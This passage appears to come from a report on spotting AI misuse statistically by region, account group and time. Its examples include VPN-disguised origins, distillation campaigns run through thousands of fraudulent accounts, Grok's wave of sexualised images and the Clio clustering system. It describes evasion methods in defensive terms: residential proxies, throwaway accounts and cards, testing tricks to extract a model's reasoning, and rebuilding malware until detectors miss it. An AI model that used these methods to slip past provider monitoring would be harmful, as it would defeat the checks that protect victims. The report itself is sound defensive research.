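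Mengesha and colleagues' own estimate combines data on chatbot use with OpenAI's figures on how often its models respond badly. It puts harmful conversations at 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, about 1.7 times as many. Exposure grew about threefold, from 4 million conversations to 12 million, so the risk per conversation fell by over 40%. The result depends on applying OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbot, and they give only a 59% probability to their conclusion that exposure is growing while the risk per conversation falls.

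The method works less well for deliberate misuse. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attempts go unreported, so there is usually no measure of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't determine a trend for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or for deepfake scams. For voice-cloning fraud, they had to use a weak substitute for the number of people targeted.

A finer breakdown of the cyberattack data can also mislead. Verizon, a telecoms company that collects breach reports from many organisations, recorded 927 breaches at financial firms in one year and 1,300 in the next, but the number recorded at large firms fell from 117 to 50. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall probably reflects changes in who contributed data. Verizon didn't know the size of most of the firms, so a few more or fewer contributors could considerably change the count for large ones.

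Missing reports also distort comparisons between places. Nearly a fifth of the world's people live in Africa, but according to Iradukunda, African countries account for about 1.3% of incidents in the OECD's database and 4.2% in the AI Incident Database. Lower use of AI may explain part of the gap, but Iradukunda attributes it mainly to weak monitoring, since harms that never become public can't enter a database. In July 2026, researchers revealed that the terrorist group Boko Haram had extensively used AI models from several companies to plan attacks and design weapons. So a region with few recorded incidents may still have serious misuse.

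### The choice of denominator

Even when counts are reliable, regions can rank differently once the counts are adjusted for population. In the FBI's 2025 data, California had the most complaints of any state, with 116,414, but ranked 13th per 100,000 residents. The District of Columbia ranked 44th by number of complaints and first per resident.

AI providers have more denominators to choose from. In this invented example, each region has one million residents.

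| Region | Accounts | Conversations | Flags | Flags per 1,000 conversations | Flags per 1,000 accounts | Flags per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300,000 | 6,000,000 | 6,000 | 1 | 20 | 6 |
| B | 50,000 | 2,000,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 | 60 | 3 |
| C | 40,000 | 200,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 25 | 1 |

Each region ranks first on a different measure. Region A has the most flags per resident because so many people there use the system. Region B has fewer users, but it has the most flags per account because each user has 40 conversations. People in region C use the system least, but it has the most flags per conversation.

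Flags per conversation are probably the best starting point for finding a change in behaviour, because heavier use alone doesn't raise the rate. But a fraudster can lower it by running thousands of harmless conversations. That wouldn't lower flags per account, though opening hundreds of extra accounts would. Flags per resident might help a local police force decide how many staff it needs, but only if the people causing harm live near their victims. A provider can calculate the first two rates for its whole service from its own logs. To compare regions by any of the three, it also needs to know where each user is, and some users disguise their location.

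## Looking for hotspots by region

Health departments use a patient's home address to stand in for the place of infection. This fails when people travel, which is why home addresses could not reveal the hotel clusters in the multistate test of Legionnaires' disease. Unlike most patients, people who misuse AI systems often have a reason to lie about where they live: the provider blocks their country, or they don't want the police to find them.

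### Four places for one case

A case of AI misuse can have four locations: where the user is, where the connection appears to come from, where the account is registered, and where the victim is. If a teenager makes a fake nude picture of a classmate, all four are probably in the same town, but in an organised operation they can be in four different countries.

A provider can only infer a user's location. One clue is the IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet, which Anthropic uses for its usage statistics, according to Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025). But a virtual private network (VPN) or a proxy passes the user's requests through a server somewhere else, so the provider sees that server's address instead. The phone number and payment card given at registration are also clues, but a user can buy or steal both. The provider learns the victim's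 location only if the conversation reveals it.

A map of connections can match the location of a fraud's victims by accident. In a 2026 case, Anthropic found that an app studio in China was using Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April, the studio used more than 4,700 of these profiles to talk to at least 25,000 people. It aimed the apps at Americans and sent its requests through a proxy in the United States. A map of connections would have placed the fraud in the victims' country only because the studio had chosen a proxy there, and it would not have shown where the fraudsters were.

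### A false hotspot in Singapore and Japan

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, is a clearer example of misuse that a regional map would have put in the wrong place. Anthropic found that Moonshot was secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. This was part of a wider effort by Chinese companies to train their models on Claude's output.

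Suppose that 4,000 of the accounts were split evenly between the two countries and that Anthropic banned them all on one day. In the first half of 2026, it banned an average of about 63,000 accounts a day worldwide. If Singapore normally has 1% of the bans and Japan 5% (both shares are invented), the map would change like this:

| Country | Normal bans per day | Bans that day | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
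| Singapore | 630 | 2,630 | More than four times as many |
| Japan | 3,150 | 5,150 | Up 63% |
| China | Few or none | Few or none | None |

If bans follow a Poisson process, Singapore's count would be 80 standard deviations above average and Japan's would be 36 above. Any usual alarm rule would flag both countries. The violations would be real and the statistics correct, but the company responsible would be in China, where the map showed nothing. Better statistics or smaller regions wouldn't help, because the recorded locations are wrong.

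The number and timing of requests would also have been weak clues. If those accounts sent only the 300,000 requests, each account averaged five or six a day, which is ordinary use. Singapore keeps the same time as Beijing, and Japan is one hour ahead, so the time of day would have revealed little.

The relay also makes it hard to say who the user was. Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi. One of them, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with China's army, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person, including video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. This customer and the person under surveillance were probably both in China, but Anthropic's map would most likely have counted the request as surveillance in Singapore or Japan.

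A false hotspot can still be useful to the provider. An investigator who examined the Singapore accounts might well notice that they belonged to one network. The danger is greater for outsiders who see only the map, such as a government that could conclude its citizens have suddenly started to misuse AI.

### Blocked countries

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in Russia or Iran, so people there must hide their location to use them. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) describes two groups that did this with VPNs. The first, apparently based in Russia, ran a fake research centre in Latin America and tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. The second, apparently in Iran, used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles about the conflict with the United States.

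The harm, or at least the intended harm, could be very local. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators claimed to have sent schools in Lima a fake email from the regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned a controversial nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, though it warns that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. A map of connections would not have shown Russia, and would have shown Peru only if the VPN had a server there.

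Ordinary users in blocked countries also need VPNs, so their conversations, and any mistaken flags on them, count towards the countries where the VPN servers are. A rise in one of those countries could mean only that a VPN service has become popular in Russia.

A user's language is often a better clue to their location than their IP address. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who promoted an institute with a street address in Israel. They wrote their instructions in Russian and asked ChatGPT to remove any sign of this from the English comments it produced. The institute's website, which they had not written with ChatGPT, called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* notes that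 a VPN can change an IP address but does not always hide signs of origin in the user's writing. Anthropic also reports that Iranian propagandists who had registered with foreign phone numbers repeatedly named their locations and employers in conversation.

A provider could therefore count flags by the language of the user's instructions as well as by IP address. Language wouldn't give a precise location, since millions of people outside Russia speak Russian. But if flags rose among users who write in Russian and appear to be in the Netherlands, an analyst would at least have reason to doubt the location given by their IP addresses.

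The published cases probably make disguised locations look more common than they are, because state propagandists try harder to hide than someone who wants a fake invoice. To decide how far to trust its own map of misuse, a provider would need to know what share of all misuse comes through VPNs, and nobody has published that figure.

### Fake nudes in schools

Regional monitoring should help most when offenders and victims are in the same place, and sexual deepfakes among pupils are the best example. In September 2023, more than 20 girls in Almendralejo, a Spanish town of about 30,000 people, learned that local boys had used an app to turn ordinary photos of them into nudes. The girls noticed first, when they heard about the pictures at school, and their families went to the police.

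Counting cases would probably not have revealed the problem sooner. The app's makers could have seen a burst of images from one small town, but fake nudes were their product, so they had no reason to treat them as misuse. The police could have counted complaints, but by the time several families had complained, those families already knew they had a common problem.

Counting reports could help where victims don't know about one another, or report to a national hotline instead of the school. A simple rule would work better than a scan here, as it does for small clusters of Legionnaires' disease. British children made 420 reports of suspected fakes to the Report Remove service in half a year, or about 16 a week. If these came at random from 4,000 secondary schools, two reports from the same school in the same week would occur by chance only about once every seven months, so a hotline would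 have time to follow up every such pair. It would need to ask each child which school they attend, and some children would probably stop reporting as a result.

### Scams and fraud compounds

When a scam is in a local language, the language helps locate the victims, since most of them must live where people speak it. Before AI, it usually helped locate the scammers too, but that link is now much weaker. The scammers in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages that didn't sound as if a foreigner had written them. Anthropic describes an operator, apparently working for China's government, who spoke no Arabic but used Claude to approach people in Syria in their own dialect and to translate their replies as they came in.

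The language of the model's *output* could therefore be a good guide to where the victims are. If there is a sudden increase in flagged conversations that produce messages in Finnish, someone is probably targeting Finland, even if the IP addresses are elsewhere. The provider could run the same scan by language instead of by area. This wouldn't work for English or Spanish, because too many countries use them.

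Victims may also share a trait other than location. One network that OpenAI disrupted looked for American men in their 40s who worked in medicine, and approached them by replying to their posts about golf. If it had defrauded 100 of them in a month, spread evenly across the 50 states, each state would have had two victims. A table by age and occupation would have shown the pattern far better than a table by state.

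All of these counts depend on flags, and the dating-app fraud might have produced very few. Its instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that no single conversation showed the deception or how the studio made money. Most of the accounts belonged to networks that resell access from China, and Anthropic often catches such accounts through general checks for account abuse. A regional count of fraud flags could therefore have stayed flat for as long as the fraud ran.

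Fraud compounds are guarded sites, many of them in South-East Asia, where criminal groups keep large numbers of workers who run online scams. A compound ought to be an obvious hotspot because so many people there use the same internet connection. In June 2025, OpenAI described a "task scam" that was likely run from Cambodia. In these scams, fraudsters typically offer people easy online work and then ask them for money. Four months later, OpenAI described a network of organised criminals that also appeared to be in Cambodia. It disrupted both operations but did not present either location as certain.

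The permutation scan misses steady hotspots, so to find a long-established scam compound in Cambodia, the provider would have to compare the country's flags per conversation with the rate in similar countries. This might reveal a compound whose workers connect openly, but a compound could avoid detection by paying for a VPN, which costs very little compared with what a successful scam brings in.

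### Politics and elections

Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026 include four operations aimed at the politics of a single country.

| Operation | People behind it | Audience | Claude accounts | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented news in Bengali | One person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh | Rural Bangladesh | 29 | Internal investigation |
| Election-manipulation platform | A company in Istanbul | Malaysia | 1 | Internal detection |
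| Tweets posing as public opinion | One person, probably in Kenya | Kenya | 1 | Tip from OpenAI |
| Pro-Russian radio and online news | A Russian speaker in Bangui | Central African Republic | 1 | Tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group |

Three of the four used a single account each, so each would have added only one to a count of accounts by region. The Malaysian platform combined census and electoral data to target voters in each of the country's 222 parliamentary constituencies. But the company that built it was in Turkey, so Malaysia would have stood out only in a count of conversations by subject.

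In Bangui, the user and the audience were in the same country, but there may have been little to flag. Anthropic says most of the material looked like an ordinary local journalist's work. Its investigators understood the operation only after a tip from outside researchers who had been following the radio station and its links to Wagner. In Kenya, the tip came from a competitor that had seen signs of the same activity on its own platform.

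The Bangladeshi operation is the best candidate for detection by region. Its operator used a program that asked Claude for 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, and produced at least 1,500 headlines, or about 100 batches. If the work took three months, Claude received roughly one batch a day from a rural district where few people probably use it. A handful of flags in a week would be enough to set off an alarm in a district that normally has none.

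This assumes that a classifier would recognise invented Bengali news as misuse and that the IP address would lead to the right district. IP addresses usually identify the right country but are much less reliable for a small town, particularly on mobile networks. The 29 accounts also all sent requests in exactly the same format, which was more distinctive than their location.

### Published figures on regional use

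Providers already publish regional data, but it covers ordinary use rather than misuse. Anthropic first broke down Claude's use by place in September 2025, as part of its Economic Index, a series on what people use Claude for. The figures came from about a million conversations, and the company set up a website where anyone can look up a US state.

The next edition, by Anthropic (2026), added regions within other countries. It measures how heavily a country uses Claude with this formula:

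usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the working-age population

Denmark, for example, has an index of 2.1, meaning that people there use Claude about twice as much as expected for the country's population. The index gives outsiders a denominator for one provider. But dividing the FBI's complaints for a state by Claude use in that state would be a mistake, because complaints are counted where victims live and Claude use is counted where users appear to be.

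Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) shows that the regional data in that edition cover a single week, from 13 to 20 November 2025. They were eight weeks old when Anthropic published them on 15 January. To protect privacy, the company analyses only tasks that appear in at least 15 conversations. Baselight, a website that hosts a copy of Economic Index data, lists further minimums of 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a US state. In a map of India from the same week, Anthropic left some states grey because it had too little data.

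Even with misuse labels, this sample would be too small to find most hotspots. India had 5.8% of 975,160 conversations, or about 56,600, and 15.5% of those came from the state of Maharashtra. If one conversation in 1,000 is misuse, the week's sample would contain:

| Place | Conversations in the sample | Expected misuse |
|---|---|---|
| India | 56,600 | 57 |
| Maharashtra | 8,800 | 9 |
| A country at the minimum of 200 | 200 | 0.2 |

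A tenfold rise in misuse across Maharashtra, which has well over 100 million people, would be obvious in a sample of conversations, but the same rise in one of its towns would add only a case or two. The provider doesn't have this problem because it can count every conversation.

According to Anthropic (2026), the company now samples conversations continuously and can follow use by the hour. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on 16 April. The analysis compared the United States with the rest of the world, so it in effect detected a two-day burst in one country. An expected burst in a popular, harmless topic is easier to find than an unexpected one in fraud, but the counting works the same way. Anthropic still publishes the data from this system as monthly totals.

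These figures divide conversations by occupation, task, type of output and purpose (work, study or personal), but none of them cover misuse. Microsoft and OpenAI have also published figures on how AI use differs between countries, but those are about adoption too. The regional breakdown in the Economic Index leaves out business customers who connect their own software to Claude, which is how an operation like Moonshot's would normally gain access.

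The index also helps show when growth in local use could cause a false cluster. Between August and November 2025, Claude use grew faster in US states that started with little of it. Anthropic's estimates imply that a state with half the average use per person would increase its share of national use by about 17% in three months. Its share of the flags would rise by about as much. Over a typical 30-day scan, the increase would be about 5%, which is too small to matter in a state with 20 flags a day but could cause a false alarm in one with many thousands.

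### Keeping disguised connections separate

A regional breakdown is most likely to help with misuse by people who make no effort to hide, such as pupils, small-time fraudsters and abusive former partners. It also works for counting victims, who generally give their real address, and a bank or police force could use those counts to warn people in the right area. A breakdown is worse than none for operations run from blocked countries, or by professionals who buy access through resellers, because it identifies the wrong places with high statistical confidence.

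A provider can reduce this harm, and make real local rises easier to see, by moving known VPN and data-centre addresses from the regional count to a separate row. Suppose a country has 20 flags a day from ordinary connections and 200 from people elsewhere who use its VPN servers. If a local group adds 20 flags, the combined count rises from 220 to 240, or 1.3 standard deviations, while the count for ordinary connections rises from 20 to 40, or 4.5 standard deviations.

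Some disguised traffic would remain in the regional count, because residential proxies send requests through the internet connections of ordinary households. Anthropic found that one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used them. Such an IP address doesn't show that the traffic is disguised, so the provider has to look for what the accounts have in common.

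## Looking for hotspots by account group and by time window

Suppose a fraud ring controls 300 accounts. An ordinary account gets a flag about once every ten days, and the ring's accounts start to get them three times as often. Among a million ordinary accounts, a search for those with two or more flags in one day would turn up about 4,700 by chance, along with only about 11 of the ring's accounts. If the provider knows that the 300 accounts belong together, it can add up their flags. It would expect 30 a day and see 90, which is 11 standard deviations above average.

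The calculation is the same for account groups as for districts, but the provider has no list of which accounts belong together. It has to infer the groups from what the accounts send, or from how they connect and pay.

### Grouping conversations by content

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe an early system for grouping by content. Anthropic built it so that analysts could see patterns in how people use Claude without reading the conversations. It has five steps:

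1. **Summarise.** A language model notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. **Embed.** A second model turns each summary into a long list of numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. **Cluster.** An algorithm called k-means sorts the lists into groups. It assigns each list to the nearest of several centre points, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
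4. **Describe.** A language model reads examples from each group and writes a title and a summary. The system then arranges the groups, often thousands of them, into a hierarchy from broad to specific.
5. **Audit.** A model removes any group whose description contains private information.

When Anthropic searches for misuse, it skips the audit and the usual minimum group size so authorised staff can trace a group back to its accounts. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 in 2024. At that price, a provider could process a million conversations a day for about $180,000 a year.

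Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test measured how well Clio sorts topics, but the share of real misuse it finds is unknown.

In real use, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were an automated network producing spam for search engines, and banned them. Clio also found accounts that used the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play, and others that resold access to Claude. Because Clio groups requests by meaning, it detected several of these operations that a search for identical text would have missed.

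K-means puts every conversation into some group, whether or not anything unusual is happening, and Clio doesn't calculate how large each group would normally be, so its groups aren't clusters in the epidemiological sense. An analyst has to notice when a group looks suspicious. Colouring the groups by growth rate on Clio's map makes this easier. A provider could also run the permutation scan with Clio's groups in place of areas, but it would have to keep the same groups from day to day, because k-means can draw different boundaries each time it runs.

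Grouping by topic can also reveal a classifier's errors. Tamkin and colleagues had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each group with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The two measures correlated fairly well (0.71). But the classifiers often wrongly flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons and advice on job applications, perhaps because CVs contain many personal details. They also missed many translations of sexually explicit text. On a map, a surge in fantasy gaming could look like a hotspot of misuse, but a list of topics would show the cause.

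Anthropic's newer tools are more specialised. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, lists "behavioral fingerprinting", classifiers for particular attack patterns, and tools that look for coordinated activity across many accounts. By September, Anthropic was using metadata to find accounts that belonged to reseller networks, and tracing them to an organisation so that it could act against the whole group instead of one account at a time. It also blocks some requests as they arrive and can require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. Anthropic gives no error rates for these tools.

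### Distillation campaigns

Many of the newer tools are meant to stop *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Companies often distil their own models, which is legitimate. Anthropic objects to rivals covertly distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had made more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. The average was about 670 exchanges per account. In September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

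These are Anthropic's own figures about its competitors. But three US security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation the same week the September figures came out, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

For some campaigns, Anthropic gives enough detail to calculate a daily average per account. The average in the Zhipu row is correct only if all the exchanges went through the 273 accounts.

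| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Zhipu, cleaning up Claude's reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | 860 |

A limit on each account would be unlikely to stop any of these. If Alibaba spread its traffic evenly, a limit of 1,000 requests a day would have let all of it through. A limit of 100 would have blocked many honest customers, since a developer with a coding agent can send several hundred requests in a day, and Alibaba could have got around it with 30,000 accounts. That isn't far beyond what resellers can supply, since Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Moonshot's accounts would have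 stayed under almost any limit.

The content of a single request doesn't help much either. Anthropic's example of a typical distillation prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. An honest user might write the same prompt. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

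To link the accounts, Anthropic used several kinds of evidence. Most of them can also have an innocent explanation.

| Evidence | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payment methods | DeepSeek's accounts | An employer pays for its staff |
| Synchronised timing | DeepSeek's accounts, which seemed to divide up the work | Many customers schedule jobs on the hour |
| Repeated prompts | Distillation prompts; the sexual role-play accounts | People copy a prompt from a popular tutorial |
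| Shared IP addresses or servers | MiniMax's infrastructure | A university or VPN puts many users behind one address |
| Metadata that matches named people | Senior staff at Moonshot | Staff use Claude for their own purposes |

Careful operators remove some of these links. The first of Alibaba's two main pools had nearly 5,000 accounts, which hid behind residential proxies and used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. The operators therefore had less need to reuse an address or a card across accounts. Repeated prompts are harder to avoid, because training a model takes a huge number of answers of the same kind. Alibaba's software inserted the same instruction into every request to make Claude write out its reasoning.

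How the provider links activity also affects whom it finds. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same reseller networks served several companies. Linking accounts by server would therefore lead to the reseller, while linking requests by prompt would separate the reseller's customers. Resellers also mix distillation with unrelated requests, which lowers the share of suspicious traffic in each account.

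Anthropic explains how it attributed these campaigns but not what first drew its attention to them. Investigators may have found the shared cards and repeated prompts only after a tip or a flag on one account. The campaigns therefore show that groups of accounts can leave strong common traces, but not whether a statistical scan would have found these groups first or how many innocent groups it would have flagged.

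### Launches, elections and other dates

A provider can also watch more closely at times when it expects misuse. Tamkin and colleagues describe two such periods in 2024. In October, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and used Clio to look for harms nobody had predicted. It also monitored conversations in the months before the US elections. Claude first picked out those about American politics and voting, Clio grouped them, and staff reviewed the groups. Most of the election-related activity staff removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibit.

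Past counts are least useful just after a launch, because a new model has no history and everyone's behaviour changes at once. The provider can still compare groups of accounts with one another. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If ordinary customers moved a tenth of their traffic on the first day (an invented figure), a group that moved half would stand out. That group might still be innocent, since some companies' software always selects the newest model.

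A provider could also keep a calendar of its rivals' launches and trials, which would give it some idea of when to look for misuse. Anthropic checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against MiniMax's public product plans. It also noticed that most of Xiaomi's requests began just as a free trial of a Xiaomi model was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to collect developers' conversations, which Xiaomi then replayed to Claude.

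### The wave of Grok images

The burst of misuse best measured by outsiders involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In December 2025, xAI added image editing to Grok. Grok has a public account on the social network X, so users could reply to a woman's photo, ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and get the result as a public post. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

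Because the posts were public, several groups could count them. Conger and colleagues, journalists at the *New York Times*, got the number of images from an analytics company and used two AI models to classify 525,000 of them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000. It judged 12,995 to be sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and scaled this up to all 4.6 million images in the period it studied. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives a single-day count by Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher.

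| Counted by | Period | What they counted | Estimate | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 3.0 million | 11,400 |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 160,000 | 6,700 |

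The highest hourly rate is only 1.7 times the lowest, which is close agreement for three counts with different periods and definitions. According to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), Oh also found that the five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

None of these counts measures abuse directly. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its total could include invented people and users who edited their own photos. Its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children comes from 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and any classifier errors would widen it.

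A simple alarm on Grok's daily total would have detected the burst almost immediately. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post, or about 35,000 a day. Over the next nine days it averaged about 490,000 a day, or 14 times as many. Detecting the burst didn't require a breakdown by region or account group, so the case supports fast counting more than local counting.

X couldn't have distinguished abuse from a popular new feature by the total alone. It would have had to look at a small sample of the images. If 41% were sexualised, as Conger and colleagues estimate, a random sample of 200 would have given the share to within about seven percentage points, and one person could have checked them in an hour or two.

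Outside researchers published figures within days. On 5 January, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing. Bloomberg published Oh's count on 7 January. X limited image creation to paying users the next day, and about a week later it said that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues published their totals on 22 January, after both restrictions.

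The abuse then continued at a lower level. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March. They collected about 2 million conversations, of which 51,477 included an image made by Grok, and could analyse 50,041 of those. About 3%, or 1,500, contained a sexualised image of a real person made without their consent. Such images appeared throughout the period.

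That 3% is probably an underestimate. The images in the other 1,436 conversations were no longer available, possibly because X had removed them for being abusive. If half of those conversations were abusive, the true share would be 4.3%. The 3% isn't comparable with the 41% or 65% from January, because Fontana and colleagues used a narrower definition. The permutation scan treats a steady low level of this kind as normal.

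Fontana and colleagues also found that users often reached the final image in small steps, by changing the clothes, then the pose or the setting. Each request may look harmless on its own, so a monitor would do better to count whole conversations than single requests.

### How misusers respond

People who misuse AI move elsewhere when they are blocked, unlike bacteria in a cooling tower. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to a second pool. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, a model with strong safeguards against this. It gave up and switched to an older Claude model and a model from another American company, because its staff judged that those models had weaker safeguards.

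A fall in one provider's count may therefore mean that the misuse has moved elsewhere. In a hypothetical example, two providers each record 2,000 flags a day. The first bans a ring responsible for 500 of them, and the ring moves most of its work to the second, where it draws 400 flags a day. The first provider's count falls by 25%, but the combined count falls by only 2.5%. The same thing can happen between one company's models. Zhipu's move from Fable to the older model would have appeared as a departure on one model's chart and an arrival on the other's.

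Displacement may also explain part of the fall in Grok's public images. Conger and colleagues report that X's restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still privately make sexual images that outsiders can't count. On X itself, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis after the second restriction but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A monitor that searched for "bikini" would have recorded a much larger improvement than the victims experienced.

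Some misusers test defences and adapt to them. One lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting its reasoning. Claude's defences stopped most of them, but the lab then used the successful tricks in a larger campaign. A suspected Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware, and rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. An alarm rule that catches a group may therefore miss the same people a few months later.

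The way misusers react to blocks and bans can also reveal them. A provider that also counts blocked requests might notice thousands of failed attempts to get around its safeguards from a few accounts before the main campaign begins. A ban can expose reserve accounts. If one group of accounts goes silent and its prompts appear in another group the same day, the same operator probably runs both.

### Lone actors and private models

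A careful person acting alone does not form a cluster. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026 (*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). They chose accounts with enough detail to study, so the true number of bans was higher. But 832 accounts in a year is only 2.3 a day worldwide. Spread evenly over 200 areas, that would be about one case per area every three months, too few for a scan to find much.

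Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much Claude had contributed, and the possible damage. The most dangerous accounts often looked ordinary in volume and in the kinds of techniques they used. The number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score. One espionage group scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out many stages of an attack by itself.

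A count of accounts also gives every case equal weight, so a very damaging attack might add only one case to the provider's chart. One person with AI agents can now do a great deal of damage. In one operation that Anthropic describes, a suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly all of the work and took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

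Google has found a similar trend. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September, covers misuse of the company's Gemini models and of other companies' tools. According to Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, its main message is that criminals and states increasingly use AI to automate and expand their attacks, and that attackers with few resources can now reach as far as a state. If so, the attackers cluster detection is most likely to miss are becoming more dangerous. For its May edition, the group also drew on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, at organisations that attackers had broken into. Such investigations can reveal a lone attacker who never stood out in a provider's logs.

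Some lone attackers work through other people's accounts. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a stolen API key, the password that lets software call a model, for about three weeks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for such credentials and victims who faced fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands. Looking for links between accounts doesn't help detect this misuse, because the account belongs to a legitimate customer. Comparing the account's current use with its past use might help, since bills that large imply a large rise in use, but an attacker who sent only a few requests a day would go unnoticed.

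Open-weight models are even harder to monitor. Their developers publish the trained model, and anyone can run it on their own computer, where no provider keeps a log. Distillation could make this problem worse. Anthropic argues that a distilled copy of Claude gains some of its abilities without its safeguards, and if a lab releases the copy openly, people can misuse those abilities unobserved.

Some tools advertised as private still pass through a provider. Xanthorox, a criminal toolkit for malware and phishing, was advertised as a self-hosted AI, but Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Google could therefore look for Xanthorox's traffic. When a model runs on the misuser's own machine, only cases that victims report or investigators uncover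 can be counted.

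## Privacy limits, access to data and who acts on an alert

A provider that finds a suspicious group of accounts in its own logs can start investigating the same day. Police forces, banks, schools and other providers depend on what it shares. Privacy rules restrict shared data most where the numbers are small, as they usually are when a hotspot first appears.

### Minimum cluster sizes

Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping conversations by topic, normally discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, so that no summary describes an identifiable person. Tamkin and colleagues also wanted to protect small communities and organisations, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. These minimums mainly limit what other people can see, because Anthropic's safety investigators work without them.

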